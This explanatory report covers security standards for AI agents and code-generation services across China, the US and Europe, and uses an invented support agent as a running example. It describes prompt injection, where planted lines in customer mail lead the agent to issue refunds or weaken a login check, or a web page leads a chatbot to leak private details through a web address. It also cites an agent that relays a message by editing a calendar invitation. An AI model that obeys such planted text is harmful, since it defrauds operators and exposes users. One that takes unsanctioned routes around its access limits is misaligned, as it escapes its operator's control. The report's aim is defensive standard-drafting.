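# Security standards for AI agents and AI-generated code, and how they grade risk

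## What a security standard does, and what agents and AI-written code change

A security standard is a published document that sets out what a product or organisation must do to withstand attack, in terms exact enough for someone other than the maker to check. Such standards exist for payment cards, cloud services, baby monitors and much else. Standards bodies are now drafting them for AI agents and code generation services. These bodies include TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and several European bodies. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools, with limited human direction. A tool is any outside function the agent can call, such as a file system, browser, payment service or database. A code generation service is an AI product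 that writes or changes software. These services range from completing a programmer's line to editing and running whole projects.

Security standards for AI agents and AI-written code can draw on a long tradition, but parts of it fit these products badly. The mismatch is easiest to see by comparison with an ordinary security requirement that works, such as the ban on default passwords.

### A guideline, a standard and a law

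For years, makers of internet of things (IoT) devices, such as connected cameras, toys and door locks, shipped every unit with the same login, often "admin, admin", and left the buyer to change it. The British government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) put unique passwords first among its thirteen guidelines for such devices. The guidelines were voluntary, and they described results and let makers decide how to achieve them.

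In June 2020 ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications, issued the same rule as part of a standard, EN 303 645. Passwords in any state other than the factory default must be unique per device or defined by the user, according to a labelling-scheme checklist in the Cyber Policy Portal that reproduces the wording. The standard was still voluntary. EU law, as EUR-Lex publishes it, defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body has adopted for repeated use and "with which compliance is not compulsory". The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade likewise distinguishes voluntary standards from compulsory technical regulations, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. Unlike a guideline, a standard allows a maker to make a claim that can be tested and found false, such as that a camera conforms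 to EN 303 645. A requirement is a statement that the product or organisation must satisfy to make that claim. Conformity assessment is the procedure, carried out by the maker or an outside body, that establishes whether the requirements are met.

The password rule became legally binding in the UK on 29 April 2024, five and a half years after it appeared as a guideline. *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023) applies it to makers of most connectable consumer products on the UK market. A maker is treated as complying if it meets the password provisions of ETSI's voluntary standard or if the product has a current label from Japan's or Singapore's scheme. The law refers specifically to the June 2020 edition of the standard, so a newer edition does not automatically change the law.

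A risk list describes things that go wrong, usually with examples and remedies, but it doesn't set requirements that a product can pass or fail. OWASP, an open community of software security practitioners, publishes the best-known ones. People drafting standards use these lists to identify which threats to cover. They then have to do much more work to turn a warning such as "default passwords are dangerous" into a requirement that a laboratory can test.

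### The parts of one requirement

A usable requirement fixes the thing covered, the duty, the test method, the pass condition and the evidence to keep.

The rule covers less than it appears to. It doesn't apply to a device in its factory-default state, since a new device may need some way in before its owner has set it up. The UK regulations also exclude cryptographic keys, some of the short codes that pair two devices, and API keys, the strings that programs use to identify themselves to each other. Excluding API keys is harmless for a baby monitor, but an agent does much of its work with them, so a drafter who copied the rule for agents would miss many important secrets.

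The duty is a single "shall" requirement that can be met in two ways. Read literally, it would allow one camera to ship with "password1" and the next with "password2", which are unique but easy to guess. ETSI covers guessable passwords in a separate provision so that a tester can report which duty a device has failed. The UK regulations cover uniqueness and guessability in one paragraph, which bans numbered sequences like these, passwords based on public information, and passwords based on serial numbers unless the maker has scrambled them using an accepted cryptographic method.

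A companion document, ETSI's *CYBER; Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2021), sets out the test method. Under the 2021 edition, the laboratory first reads the maker's account of how the device gets its passwords and judges whether that process would make each one unique. It then tests the device by scanning the network for login mechanisms the maker didn't mention, checking that the device forces the owner to set any password described as user-defined, and comparing the actual passwords with the maker's account.

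The test demands less than the requirement itself, because no laboratory can inspect every camera a maker produces. A device passes the second stage if the maker's documents list every login the laboratory finds, the owner has to set the passwords meant to be owner-defined, and there is "no indication" that the other passwords are generated differently from how the maker described. In practice, a device counts as having passwords that are "unique per device" if the documented method for generating them is sound and the laboratory's tests find nothing that contradicts it. ETSI also allows a third verdict, inconclusive, when the documents or equipment are inadequate for a proper test, and a product with one inconclusive requirement cannot pass overall.

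As evidence, the maker supplies a declaration of which provisions the device meets and a technical description of how it meets them. Without the description, the laboratory would have nothing to compare the device with. Under the UK regulations, the maker must also keep a statement of compliance for ten years or for as long as the promised security updates last, whichever is longer.

### How an agent works

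In an invented example, a firm that sells accounting software puts an agent on its support mailbox. The agent can read the mail, edit the firm's code and issue refunds. The firm is the operator, meaning the organisation that deploys an agent and sets its permissions.

An agent is built around a language model, which by itself can only take in and produce text. Ordinary software around the model does the rest. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop of planning, action and tool calls, with short-term memory for the current task, long-term memory that persists after the task ends, and connections to outside services.

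Suppose a customer writes that the invoice export keeps crashing and that she wants last month's fee back. The software around the model combines the operator's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, any relevant notes from the long-term store and her message into one long text. The model responds with a request, in a fixed format, to look up her payments. The software runs that request against the payment service, using a credential it holds for this purpose, such as an API key, and adds the result to the text. The model then processes the longer text and outputs its next request, which might be to issue the refund. It goes on to request opening the export code, changing a few lines and running the tests. The loop ends when the model outputs a reply to the customer, perhaps with a note for the long-term store. Nobody at the firm approves any of these steps unless the operator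 has built in a pause for approval.

The payment service receives a valid key and a well-formed request, so it cannot determine whether the firm wanted the refund.

Lazer and colleagues sort AI systems into five levels of autonomy, from fixed outputs at level 0 to continuous, open-ended action at level 4. The support agent would be at about level 3, which covers systems that plan and act with little oversight. They mark this level as high risk. The scale is useful, but it measures only independence. Without the refund tool and access to code, the agent would be just as independent but could do far less damage.

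### What the support agent breaks

The password rule works partly because a camera does the same few things throughout its life. Least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its current task needs, works partly for the same reason. The *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* treats it as a foundation of good engineering, which for devices means closing unused ports, switching off unused services, and cutting the code down to what the service needs. These steps assume fixed functions that someone can list. But the support agent needs the payment key and no access to code for a billing complaint, and the reverse for a bug report, and nobody knows which has arrived until something has read the mail. The easiest option for the operator is to grant all access all the time, which is what least privilege is meant to prevent.

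AI security has relied on the same assumption. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that early work in the field treated models as narrow components with bounded tasks, such as image recognition or fraud detection. Lazer and colleagues judge that most current controls are still designed for systems that are short-lived, narrow or supervised by humans.

A deeper change is that agents don't keep instructions separate from data. Programmers work hard to keep the two apart in ordinary software. Processors can block the execution of memory that holds data, and a well-written database query treats a visitor's input as a value to look up, never as a command. As Mostafavi (2026) points out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, an agent's model receives everything as one stretch of text, so an email or a web page can end up working as a command. In an attack called prompt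 injection, someone places instructions in content that an AI system reads, so that it acts on them as if its user had given them. For example, a stranger could write to the support address with a question about invoices and, further down, a line telling the agent to refund the last twenty orders to a certain account.

Validation, the usual defence against bad input, does little against the hostile mail, because the mail is valid text in a place meant for text. The Code of Practice calls for devices to validate incoming data, but its examples of bad input are program code where a device expects a user's text, and a temperature outside the sensor's range.

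Mostafavi overstates the point in writing that the old boundary "collapses entirely" and that any untrusted text amounts to executable code. A processor runs the code it receives, whereas a model may ignore a planted instruction. The surrounding software is also still ordinary software, and it can refuse a twentieth refund whatever the model outputs. But the boundary inside the model is unreliable, which is a problem for anyone drafting a standard, because no maker can promise to meet a duty like "the agent shall not follow instructions in customer mail" every time.

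An agent is also hard to test. The password test depends on repeatable behaviour, so that what the laboratory sees in one device will hold for the next one off the line. An agent in the same state can produce quite different sequences of tool calls, because the model's output is partly random and small changes of wording can change it. Suppose a certain hostile email succeeds on one run in a hundred, independently each time. A tester who tries it ten times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs roughly 300 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Finding "no indication" of a fault is therefore decent evidence about a password generator but very weak evidence about an agent after ten runs.

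Some duties in the UK regulations depend on the "manufacturer's intended purpose", the use given on the label, in the instructions or in the advertising. The model inside the support agent has no such purpose. It is a general-purpose system, one that can serve many purposes, most of which its maker did not fix in advance, and its maker may never have heard of the accounting firm. The firm does have a purpose in mind, which helps a good deal, but "deal with support mail" covers refunds, bug fixes and anything else a customer asks for.

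The last assumption is that each line of code has a human author. Security rules for software development are generally written for code that a programmer wrote and can explain, and that a colleague read before it shipped. The support agent's fix to the invoice export has no human author to ask. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI-written code may spread insecure patterns faster than review and repair can keep up, though how much that matters depends on how often the code is flawed. Mostafavi adds that coding agents tend to have broad rights to read and write files, so a mistake in a plan can damage the whole project. Both problems can occur together in the running example. If a line planted in a customer's email leads the agent to weaken a login check, every copy of the software the firm ships afterwards will have a security hole, which is much worse than twenty stolen refunds.

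Existing standards still cover many tasks well, such as storing the payment key safely, patching the mail server and answering reports of security holes. Gekker and colleagues urge standards writers to extend proven methods and invent new ones only where AI makes them necessary.

### Three drafting problems

Securing the agent is the first problem. Gekker and colleagues reduce any AI security standard to three questions: which components need protection, what threatens them, and what counts as adequate protection for each. A drafter can answer the first two fairly easily for the support agent. The third is harder because, they write, organisations have "no common basis" for deciding what "secure" means for an agent. They want to replace phrases like "adequately protect" with requirements that can be measured, such as how quickly a monitor detects an attack and how often it raises a false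 alarm. Several of them work for firms that sell AI security testing or monitoring and would gain from such standards, as the paper discloses. But the password rule supports their argument, since it works because a laboratory can tell whether a device has met it.

Securing the code is a separate problem because the code stays in use after the session that produced it ends. If the firm switched off the support agent, the agent's edits would still be running on customers' machines. A requirement can apply to the service that writes the code, to the code itself, or to the firm that accepts and ships it, and each needs different tests.

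The remaining problem is how to grade the risk of a system when nobody knows its uses in advance. This hardly arose with the password rule, because unique passwords are cheap and the labelling checklist requires them at all four of its levels. Controls on agents, such as having a person approve every refund, can be expensive, so a drafter will want to reserve the strictest ones for the systems that could do the most harm. To do that, the drafter must classify systems by kind of risk and then grade each by seriousness. The support agent is hard to classify because it belongs under customer service, payments and software development at once. Grading it is also difficult, since its grade should rise when the firm connects it to the payroll, even though the model has not changed. The model's maker cannot grade uses it doesn't know about, and the firm, which knows the uses, may know very little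 about the model.

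## Who is writing the standards and how binding they are

In December 2026 no country had a compulsory security standard for AI agents in force. China has started to write one, and Yi (2026), in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, a report for a Chinese telecoms newspaper, calls it the world's first. Nearly everything else that standards bodies have produced on agents is guidance, a draft or a request for comment. Buyers, regulators and courts may still use a voluntary document to judge whether a firm took reasonable care, and governments can turn one into law in several ways.

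### China

TC260 has far more projects under way than any other committee. In January 2025 it circulated a plan for AI security standards, and its projects since then cover agents, code generation services and a method for grading AI applications by risk. The texts on code generation and grading are still drafts.

In spring 2026 the committee set up a dedicated AI working group, WG9. The group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report by an office that follows Chinese standards for the European standards bodies. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs the group. At its first meeting the group had eight new proposals for the year and five standards already in progress. By its third meeting, on 18 July, it was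 preparing to release security standards for AI in six sectors for public comment, according to Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026).

The letters at the start of a Chinese document's number show how binding it is. GB marks a mandatory national standard. Under China's Standardization Law, nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that does not meet one. GB/T marks a recommended national standard, which firms may adopt or ignore.

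GB/Z marks a guidance document, which carries even less weight. The GB/Z 185-2026 series, published in June 2026, covers how agents identify themselves, find each other and call tools. Ma (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, reports eight documents in the series, while etnet's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026) gives the number as seven. Industry associations also issue standards, marked with the letter T. The China Software Industry Association's *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), which covers the security of agent behavior, took effect on 10 October 2025, the day it was published.

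TC260's practice guides are not standards. The committee's secretariat organises and issues them itself, and the preface to TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a January draft on AI applications in general, describes them as standards-related technical documents that publicise the standards and offer practical guidance. They can be issued faster than standards. On 1 July 2026 TC260 released one on deploying and using agents. According to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, it guides individuals and organisations through assessing, running and decommissioning an agent, in line with China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

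Four weeks later the committee published a draft guide on how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) lists identity authentication and access control among the safeguards the guide recommends. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026), the public had two weeks to comment, until 12 August.

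Policy documents sit above the standards. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and the ministries for planning and industry jointly issued an opinion on agents. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, an analysis for companies, notes that the opinion is a policy document but interprets it as a sign of where regulators are heading, because it already contains security minimums and a framework for classifying and grading agents.

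The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 followed on 14 September. It sets out principles, a catalogue of risks and recommended measures. Version 1.0, from 2024, covered risks inherent in AI and its uses, and version 2.0 added knock-on effects such as those on employment. Version 3.0 adds agents and AI in physical machines, and recommends tighter management of open-source software and supply chains. The framework is voluntary, but in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products.

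### The mandatory standard on agent applications

The binding standard began with the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), a notice dated 27 June. The agent project, number 20263116-Q-252, is first on a list of 29 mandatory standards that also covers products such as milling machines and electric wheelchairs. The drafters have 18 months, the longest timetable on the list, so the text should be ready around the end of 2027. The CAC is responsible for the project and TC260 runs the work. The drafters are the state-owned phone company China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency centre. The agent standard is the only one of the 29 due to get an English version, presumably because foreign makers will have to meet it.

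SESEC described the proposed scope in April. The standard would apply to agent applications that run on phones, computers, wearables or in the cloud and that can call system or local tools to carry out what a user wants. Manufacturers, developers and operators would all have duties, from design through to maintenance. SESEC lists provisions on:

- identifying the agent
- its use of system permissions
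- its calls to tools
- the collection and use of data
- human intervention in high-risk operations
- protection of inputs and outputs
- keeping logs and monitoring behaviour
- blocking abnormal behaviour and shutting the agent down in an emergency

For the accounting firm's support agent, this would roughly mean that the payment service could distinguish the agent from a clerk, a person would step in before a large refund, and someone could stop the agent halfway and later reconstruct what it did.

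Yi's July report, which covers only agent products and services for the public, has a narrower scope than SESEC's April report. Firms that use agents only on their own code or accounts would have duties under the April wording but might have none under the July wording.

The same working group is developing a second mandatory standard, on AI companions and other services that imitate people. The drafters wrote it alongside a CAC regulation on the same subject, but it needed significant revision to match the final regulation, which the CAC issued in April 2026. WG9's leaders now expect the standard to be approved in April 2027, a year after the regulation it supports.

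### The United States

NIST is not a regulator, and it has chosen to let industry write the standards for AI agents. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The launch notice, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, outlines support for industry-led standards and open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the output as "voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standardization".

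A month earlier NIST had asked the public for information on securing agents. The request covered threats, technical controls, ways to assess security, safeguards in deployment and research priorities, according to Collins (2026) in *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*. Answers were due by 9 March. A separate paper on identity and authorisation drew more than 600 responses, and Booth (2026) published the resulting design principles in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. A full practice guide is still to come, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST, NSA and CISA also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) in October, which is voluntary too.

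The NIST work closest to a set of requirements is a series of overlays to SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Each control has a number, such as AC-06 for least privilege. A companion document lists the baseline controls for systems of low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adjusts that baseline for a particular kind of system. It can change a control's wording, fill in a value the catalogue leaves open, or add an explanation.

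NIST (2026) showed how this would work for AI in an outline dated January. The outline covers predictive systems, such as software that forecasts when a machine will fail or screens job applicants. It tabulates eleven sample controls. NIST added explanation to all of them, suggested a value for one and reworded none. For AC-06, it added that an organisation should give the minimum set of rights to its models and data pipelines as well as to its users. Gekker and colleagues recommend this approach of extending proven methods first. However, NIST assumes that an organisation using the overlays already runs a security programme and has the moderate baseline in place. A small firm that has never used SP 800-53 would have to set up both before it could use the overlay.

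The overlays are also late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the target to the quarter ending in June 2026. At the start of December, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed nothing newer than the outline. NIST plans to release the volume on agents last and intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

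The page's title uses the US government's new term for AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order defines SI as the same technologies that US law already calls AI, not more powerful ones, so an "SI agent" in a NIST text from November is the same thing as an "AI agent" in one from June. Agencies don't have to alter older documents, so anyone searching for NIST's work on agents needs both terms.

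### Europe, the international bodies and others

The EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to withstand attacks, but it covers this in a few general sentences. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details, and prEN 18282 is their draft standard on cybersecurity.

A finished standard of this kind gains legal force when the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. A maker that follows it then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume the product meets the legal duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A maker may still follow a draft or use another approach, but it must then prove from scratch that its product complies.

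The accounting firm would probably gain nothing from prEN 18282 even once it is final, since answering mail and paying refunds are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act affects the firm more directly. It covers software and connected hardware sold in the EU, whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. If the support agent weakens a login check in the accounting software, the firm is responsible as the manufacturer. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are also preparing standards for this Act, and these standards carry the same presumption of conformity.

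Europe has one published standard on AI security in general, ETSI's EN 304 223. It came out in January 2026 and sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems. Like ETSI's standard for connected cameras, it grew out of a voluntary British code of practice. Meeting it does not yet create a presumption of conformity with any EU law.

The international bodies ISO and IEC had a draft standard on security threats to AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090, in 2025. It offers only guidance, so makers will not be able to claim conformity with it. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has opened a work item called *Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent*.

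China Mobile, which leads the drafting of China's binding standard, is also trying to shape how the rest of the world tests agents. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, by Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), who all work for the company, proposes 55 metrics for testing agents. They filed it as a draft with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical protocols. Anyone may file such a draft, and theirs lapses on 6 January 2027 unless they renew it.

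Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, is voluntary advice for organisations that deploy them. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, is a list of risks.

| Document | Body | Legal force | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic security requirements for agent applications (20263116-Q-252) | TC260, for the CAC | Mandatory once in force | Project approved 27 June 2026; 18 months to complete |
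| Standards on code generation services and on risk grading | TC260 | None yet | Drafts |
| GB/Z 185-2026, agent interconnection | China's standards administration | Guidance | Published June 2026 |
| Practice guide on deploying and using agents | TC260 secretariat | Guidance | Published 1 July 2026 |
| Practice guide on agent interaction | TC260 secretariat | Guidance | Draft; comments closed 12 August 2026 |
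| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Chinese government | Not binding; a benchmark for regulators | Published 14 September 2026 |
| AI overlays to SP 800-53 | NIST | Voluntary | Outline for predictive AI, January 2026; nothing yet on agents |
| Agent identity guide | NIST | Voluntary | Design principles, 27 October 2026; full guide to come |
| prEN 18282 | CEN and CENELEC | Presumption of conformity with the AI Act, once cited | Draft |
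| Cyber Resilience Act standards | CEN, CENELEC and ETSI | Presumption of conformity with that Act, once cited | In preparation; main duties apply 11 December 2027 |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Voluntary | Published January 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC | Guidance | Draft in 2025 |
| Agent governance framework | Singapore | Voluntary | Published January 2026 |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | Risk list | Published December 2025 |

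### How a voluntary document comes to bind

Britain made its password rule binding by writing it into regulations, and the EU relies on the presumption of conformity. China can convert a voluntary standard into a mandatory one. Under the June notice that launched the agent standard, for example, a mandatory standard is to replace GB/T 44421, a recommended 2024 standard on fitting orthopaedic braces. According to etnet, China's market regulator also plans to make the part of the GB/Z 185 series on agents' identity codes mandatory when the time is right, so a maker who treats that part as optional may have to rebuild its product later.

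A labelling scheme can give force to a document that ranks well below a standard. The CAC proposed a cybersecurity label for connected products in November 2025, starting with consumer cameras. In March 2026 TC260's secretariat circulated a draft practice guide on cameras as the basis for the tests. SESEC reports that a national standard on the subject was proposed only afterwards. A camera maker who wanted the label would therefore have to follow the guide, though it is not binding on its own.

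In the United States, the pressure to follow these standards comes mostly from buyers and supervisors. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm advising clients on the agent initiative, notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding regulations but often shape procurement standards and supervisors' expectations, especially in finance. A bank that wants to buy the accounting software, for example, might send the firm selling it a questionnaire based on NIST's identity principles. The firm can answer no, but the bank may then buy elsewhere. If the firm promises in the contract to follow the principles, violating them is a breach.

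The federal government is a very large buyer, and NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. The overlays could also gain force through federal agencies. NIST tells readers to borrow "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as they like, but federal agencies must by law draw their security controls from SP 800-53. An agency that has to apply least privilege to an agent would need a good reason to depart from a NIST text explaining how.

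Liability can also make standards binding, but more slowly. Mondaq's analysis draws on OWASP's list of agent risks and sets out the legal consequences of each for a Chinese company. For instance, a firm that kept no inventory of its agent's components and never checked where they came from might have failed in its duty of reasonable security management. This is a lawyer's forecast, and the analysis cites no court judgment to support it. But it shows how a list that sets no requirements can influence what a court expects of a careful firm.

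### Whether to bind now

When the CAC proposed the mandatory agent standard, some in the committee's audience objected. According to SESEC, they said that the definition of an agent is unclear, the technology is immature, and binding rules could hold back innovation if they come too early. SESEC doesn't name the objectors or give their evidence.

Yi argues for a common minimum standard because agents are spreading through industry faster than expected, and the danger has moved from what a system says to what it does, including leaked data, uncontrolled permissions and misused tools. Yi says the standard would give regulators a legal basis for supervision, market admission and testing. The report offers no figures on harm, and it is hardly neutral, since it also praises China Mobile's technical leadership at length.

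A better argument for a binding minimum standard is that if the support agent opens a hole in the accounting software, the firm's customers suffer most of the loss. They also had no way to see how the firm had set the agent up. A competitor that skips the controls saves money and can charge less. Voluntary standards do little about this, because the firms that adopt them tend to be those that would have been careful anyway.

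The immaturity of the technology matters more for some provisions than for others. Most of the items on SESEC's list concern the ordinary software around the model. Programmers have known for decades how to keep a log, cap a refund or cut off a process, so a law can reasonably require these measures. Protecting the agent's inputs is harder, because no maker can yet rule out prompt injection. Agent identity falls between these two cases. Biometric Update reports that NIST concedes today's standards and technology don't fully meet its principles for agent identity. A law that required all of those principles at once would put every maker in breach.

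Neither side has much evidence about how standards affect innovation. Testing has a fixed cost, which is harder for a start-up to cover than for China Mobile. But NIST argues that a lack of confidence in agents could stunt their adoption, and a credible minimum standard might provide some of that confidence. The disagreement is also partly political. CAISI's mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and a mandatory Chinese standard that applied to American agents would be an obvious candidate.

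Makers had years to get used to the password rule before it became law, but China's agent standard will have a much shorter trial. TC260 released its practice guide on deploying agents four days after the notice that launched the binding standard, so the drafters have about 18 months to learn from the guide while they write the standard. It would be sensible to make binding only what a laboratory can already check and leave the rest in practice guides, which the committee can revise within weeks. According to Yi's report, the requirements will be testable and leave room for innovation, which suggests the drafters have something similar in mind.

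The complaint about the definition is the hardest to answer. A vague definition is workable in a voluntary standard, because a maker unsure whether its product counts as an agent can choose not to claim conformity. Under a mandatory standard, the same maker risks selling an illegal product. SESEC describes the scope as applications that call tools to carry out what a user wants, which, read literally, includes a phone assistant that sets an alarm. The vocabulary is also unsettled in Washington, where the September order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and to say whether it should replace the existing definition of AI.

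## Deciding what the standard covers and who must comply

A standard's scope clause defines which products the standard covers, which failures it addresses and who must comply. A drafter should settle the scope first because, for example, a rule that a person must approve large refunds is useless until someone has decided which systems need the approval step and who has to build it.

Any definition of an agent can be tested on three systems. The first is a chatbot that does nothing but search the web to answer questions. The second is a nightly script that asks a model to label each of the day's emails "billing", "bug" or "other", and files them in matching folders. The third is the accounting firm's support agent, which reads mail, edits code and issues refunds. At first sight, a good definition would include only the support agent.

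### What the published definitions include

ISO/IEC 22989, an international AI vocabulary from 2022, has the broadest definition of an agent. As Yang Qiongqian quotes it in a slide deck on agent security, an agent is an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment" and acts to achieve its goals. This definition arguably covers all three systems, and it also covers a thermostat.

The EU's AI Act doesn't define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls this deliberate, since the Act regulates AI systems whatever their design. The Act's definition of an AI system covers all three cases, because each contains a model that infers from its input what to output. This breadth is less of a problem in the Act than it would be in a standard for agents, because most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is used for.

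Nannini and colleagues describe agents by five traits: they plan, call outside tools, carry out intermediate steps by themselves, change things outside themselves, and adjust to results. The chatbot changes nothing outside itself, and the script neither plans nor adjusts, so only the support agent has all five. The traits describe agents, but a legal test based on them would be easy to evade. If a standard required all five, a maker could avoid having to comply by preventing its agent from retrying a failed step.

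NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The request covers only agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", and it excludes chatbots not set up to act autonomously. Anthropic (2026), which develops models and sells agents, defined agents more loosely in its reply to NIST, as systems that decide what actions to take and then take them for a user, using outside tools. That definition includes a chatbot that decides what to search for and then searches.

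China has two definitions of an agent. The May 2026 policy opinion defines agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The Chinese text, which Sinocism prints beside its own translation, joins the five abilities with "and", so a system presumably needs them all. The script makes no decisions, so it doesn't qualify. The chatbot is harder to place, because the definition sets no minimum for abilities such as memory or execution.

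According to SESEC's April summary, the planned mandatory standard covers applications that can call "system or local tools" to do what a user wants. The wording doesn't require the model to choose the action, so the standard could cover the script. It may not cover the chatbot, because a search engine on a distant server may be neither a system tool nor a local one. Yi's July description limits the standard to products and services for the public. This makes it unclear whether even the support agent is covered, because members of the public write to it but only the firm runs it.

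| Definition | Chatbot with web search | Nightly script | Support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Included | Included | Included |
| AI Act ("AI system") | Included | Included | Included |
| Nannini and colleagues' five traits | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| NIST's request | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| Anthropic's reply | Included | Excluded | Included |
| China's May policy | Unclear | Excluded | Included |
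| China's mandatory standard, April wording | Unclear | Probably included | Included |
| China's mandatory standard, July wording | Included if offered to the public | Probably excluded | Unclear |

### Defining the scope by effects

Small changes to the script and the chatbot make the answer less clear. Suppose the firm adds a fourth label, "refund due", and the script pays whenever the model outputs it. The script still plans nothing and calls the same functions in the same order, but a stranger can now obtain a refund by writing an email that gets the model to output "refund due". For that one action the script is as dangerous as the support agent, yet most definitions based on planning or discretion would exclude it.

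The chatbot can also do damage if it has seen anything private. An instruction planted on a web page might lead it to request a web address containing the user's details, which the address's owner can then read in the server's log. This leaks the details without changing anything outside the chatbot in the sense NIST seems to mean.

A drafter could therefore ask whether text the system reads can change what it does or sends outside itself. The standard could exempt effects as small as those of the original script, where a hostile email can at worst end up in the wrong folder. It would cover the refund script and the chatbot with private data. This scope is wider than NIST's, so it works only if the grading that follows keeps the duties light for minor systems. Nannini and colleagues take a similar position on EU law, advising providers to start with an inventory of the agent's external actions,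 data flows, connected systems and affected people, and to worry less about the type of system.

Anthropic regards the lack of a settled definition as partly healthy, and warns that prescriptive rules could lock in particular designs too early. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but the worry is reasonable. A scope based on effects largely addresses that worry, because it doesn't mention any design.

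The drafter also has to decide whether the standard covers failures that involve no attacker. Anthropic gives the example of an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Nobody hacked the agent, and it had permission to edit the calendar. Anthropic argues that NIST's earlier publications had no category for this, although NIST's January request includes uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective. Such failures are hard to test for because the same calendar edit could be resourceful or unwanted, depending on what the user intended. But a standard can still require a cap on the refunds an agent can issue, which limits the loss whether or not an attacker caused it.

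### Giving each duty to a party that can perform it

One company trained the support agent's model, a software house built the agent around it, the accounting firm operates the agent, and providers such as the payment service supply its tools. The agent's users are harder to define. An employee who gives the agent a task is plainly a user. The customer who emails about her invoice also gets the agent to act, but the firm wouldn't want her to have an employee's authority. A standard that allows the agent to obey "the user" therefore has to specify who that is.

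Attaching duties to roles makes sense because one company can hold several of these roles. If the accounting firm had built the agent itself, it would need to meet the builder's duties as well as the operator's.

Suppose a standard required the operator to ensure that the model ignores instructions in customers' mail. The accounting firm rents the model over the internet and cannot retrain it. It could switch to another model, which would probably have the same weakness, or give up the agent. More likely it would sign the declaration of conformity without fixing the weakness. The model's developer, which is best placed to reduce the flaw at its source, would have no obligation to do so. It would also be a mistake to hold the developer responsible for least privilege, because it does not know that one of its customers has connected the model to a payroll.

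It works better to split the problem among the developer, the builder and the operator. The developer can measure how often planted instructions succeed against its model in a stated test, give the result to agent builders, and warn them when it learns of a new flaw. The builder can provide a refund cap that the model cannot change. The operator can set the cap assuming that some attacks will succeed. Anthropic divides the work in much the same way, with developers making the model more robust and deployers isolating the agent, restricting its access, monitoring it and keeping logs. That leaves Anthropic's customers with a lot of work, but it involves things they control.

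The warnings can also help attackers, because a list of attacks that work on a model is as useful to them as to builders. NIST asked which disclosures might create new vulnerabilities. A standard can deal with this risk by having the developer send details to its customers in confidence.

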